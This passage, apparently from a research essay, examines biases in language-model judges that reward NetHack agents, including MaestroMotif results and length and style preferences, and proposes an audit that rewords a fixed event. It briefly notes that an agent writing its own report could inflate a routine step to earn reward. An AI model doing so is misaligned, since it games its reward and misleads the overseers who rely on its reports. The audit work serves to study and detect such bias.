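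| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Motif | Trained on task reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

These are large improvements, especially since the other two methods trained separately for each task. But we can't tell from the comparison how much came from having people name the skills, because MaestroMotif also gives the judge more information, divides the work between skills and uses code to choose among them. The way the skills are trained also matters. When each skill was trained in separate episodes, the agent learned most of them poorly, because it can't practise trading until it can find a shop.

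People could correct a language model that proposes too few routine goals by naming the skills themselves, but the correction then depends on what they list. None of the five skills is mainly about upkeep, although the Discoverer has to survive. People who find eating too obvious to mention in a forum post might also leave it off a list of skills. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen skills limit what the agent can do, but they didn't test whether adding a skill for food would help.

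A user can also mention upkeep, such as eating, in the request. MaestroMotif sometimes succeeded at the task that required eating in the Gnomish Mines after getting hungry, where the request explicitly mentioned the meal. This is weak evidence about whether it would eat during a long task if the user mentioned only the destination.

### Length and style preferences

A caption can make the same event look better or worse. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* found length preferences in judges of written answers, and *CapRL++* found them in judges of image captions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found a preference for common words.

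These results only partly apply to agents. A chatbot can lengthen its answers, but a NetHack agent can't change the game's messages and can only seek out events with longer ones. Game messages are only a few words long, so a preference measured on answers of several paragraphs may be much weaker or absent. The two caption judges in *CapRL++* had opposite biases, so a designer can't just subtract a standard correction for length.

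The chat results are more relevant when a model writes the captions or an agent reports on its own work. An agent that writes its own report can make a routine step sound impressive without doing anything differently. For agents with fixed captions, the most direct evidence is still the general preference for longer messages that the Motif team found.

### Auditing the judge with a fixed event

A designer can measure this problem by describing one event in several ways. The event stays the same, so a good judge should have no preference between the descriptions. An audit for a meal could use these four captions:

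| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Short | You eat the ration. | You devour the ration. |
| Long | You take the ration out of your pack and eat it. | You tear the ration out of your pack and devour it. |

Both short captions have four words and both long ones have eleven. Comparing captions within a row tests the effect of vividness, and comparing them within a column tests the effect of length. The judge should see each of the six pairs in both orders, because it may also favour the first caption. It should also be able to decline to choose, as Motif's judge could. People would need to check that the captions describe the same event, because "devour" might suggest that the character is starving.

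The formula that turns choices into rewards gives the size of the effect. If the judge picks the vivid caption 60% of the time, the gap in reward is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

This number is useful only when compared with the gaps in reward between different events. If opening a door scores only 0.3 higher than eating when both captions are plain, a vivid caption for eating could make it score higher than opening the door. Even a smaller shift could matter in Motif if it moved a message across the threshold below which rewards become zero.

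*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* includes a test of this general kind. It kept the recorded behaviour the same and reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, to check how robust the similarity score was. It didn't vary length and vividness separately. Other tests changed the instruction so that the behaviour no longer fulfilled it, for example by adding "do not". The scores often stayed high, even though training had included similar examples to teach the model the difference. An audit should therefore include some pairs with different meanings, because a judge that ignores the words would also score two descriptions of the same meal equally.

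A judge that passes the audit could still have reporting bias. For example, it may overrate killing a dragon no matter how the caption describes it. Detecting this bias requires the test suggested for NetHack's messages, which compares reporting rates with rewards for equally useful events.

Running the fixed-event audit on NetHack messages would take fairly little compute. At ONI's labelling speed during training, one graphics processor could relabel its roughly 70,000 distinct messages in less than two hours. A designer could rewrite the messages in a plain style of similar length, label both versions and train agents on each set of labels. If the agents' behaviour differed by more than the usual variation between training runs, that would show that the wording had affected the agents as well as the judge.
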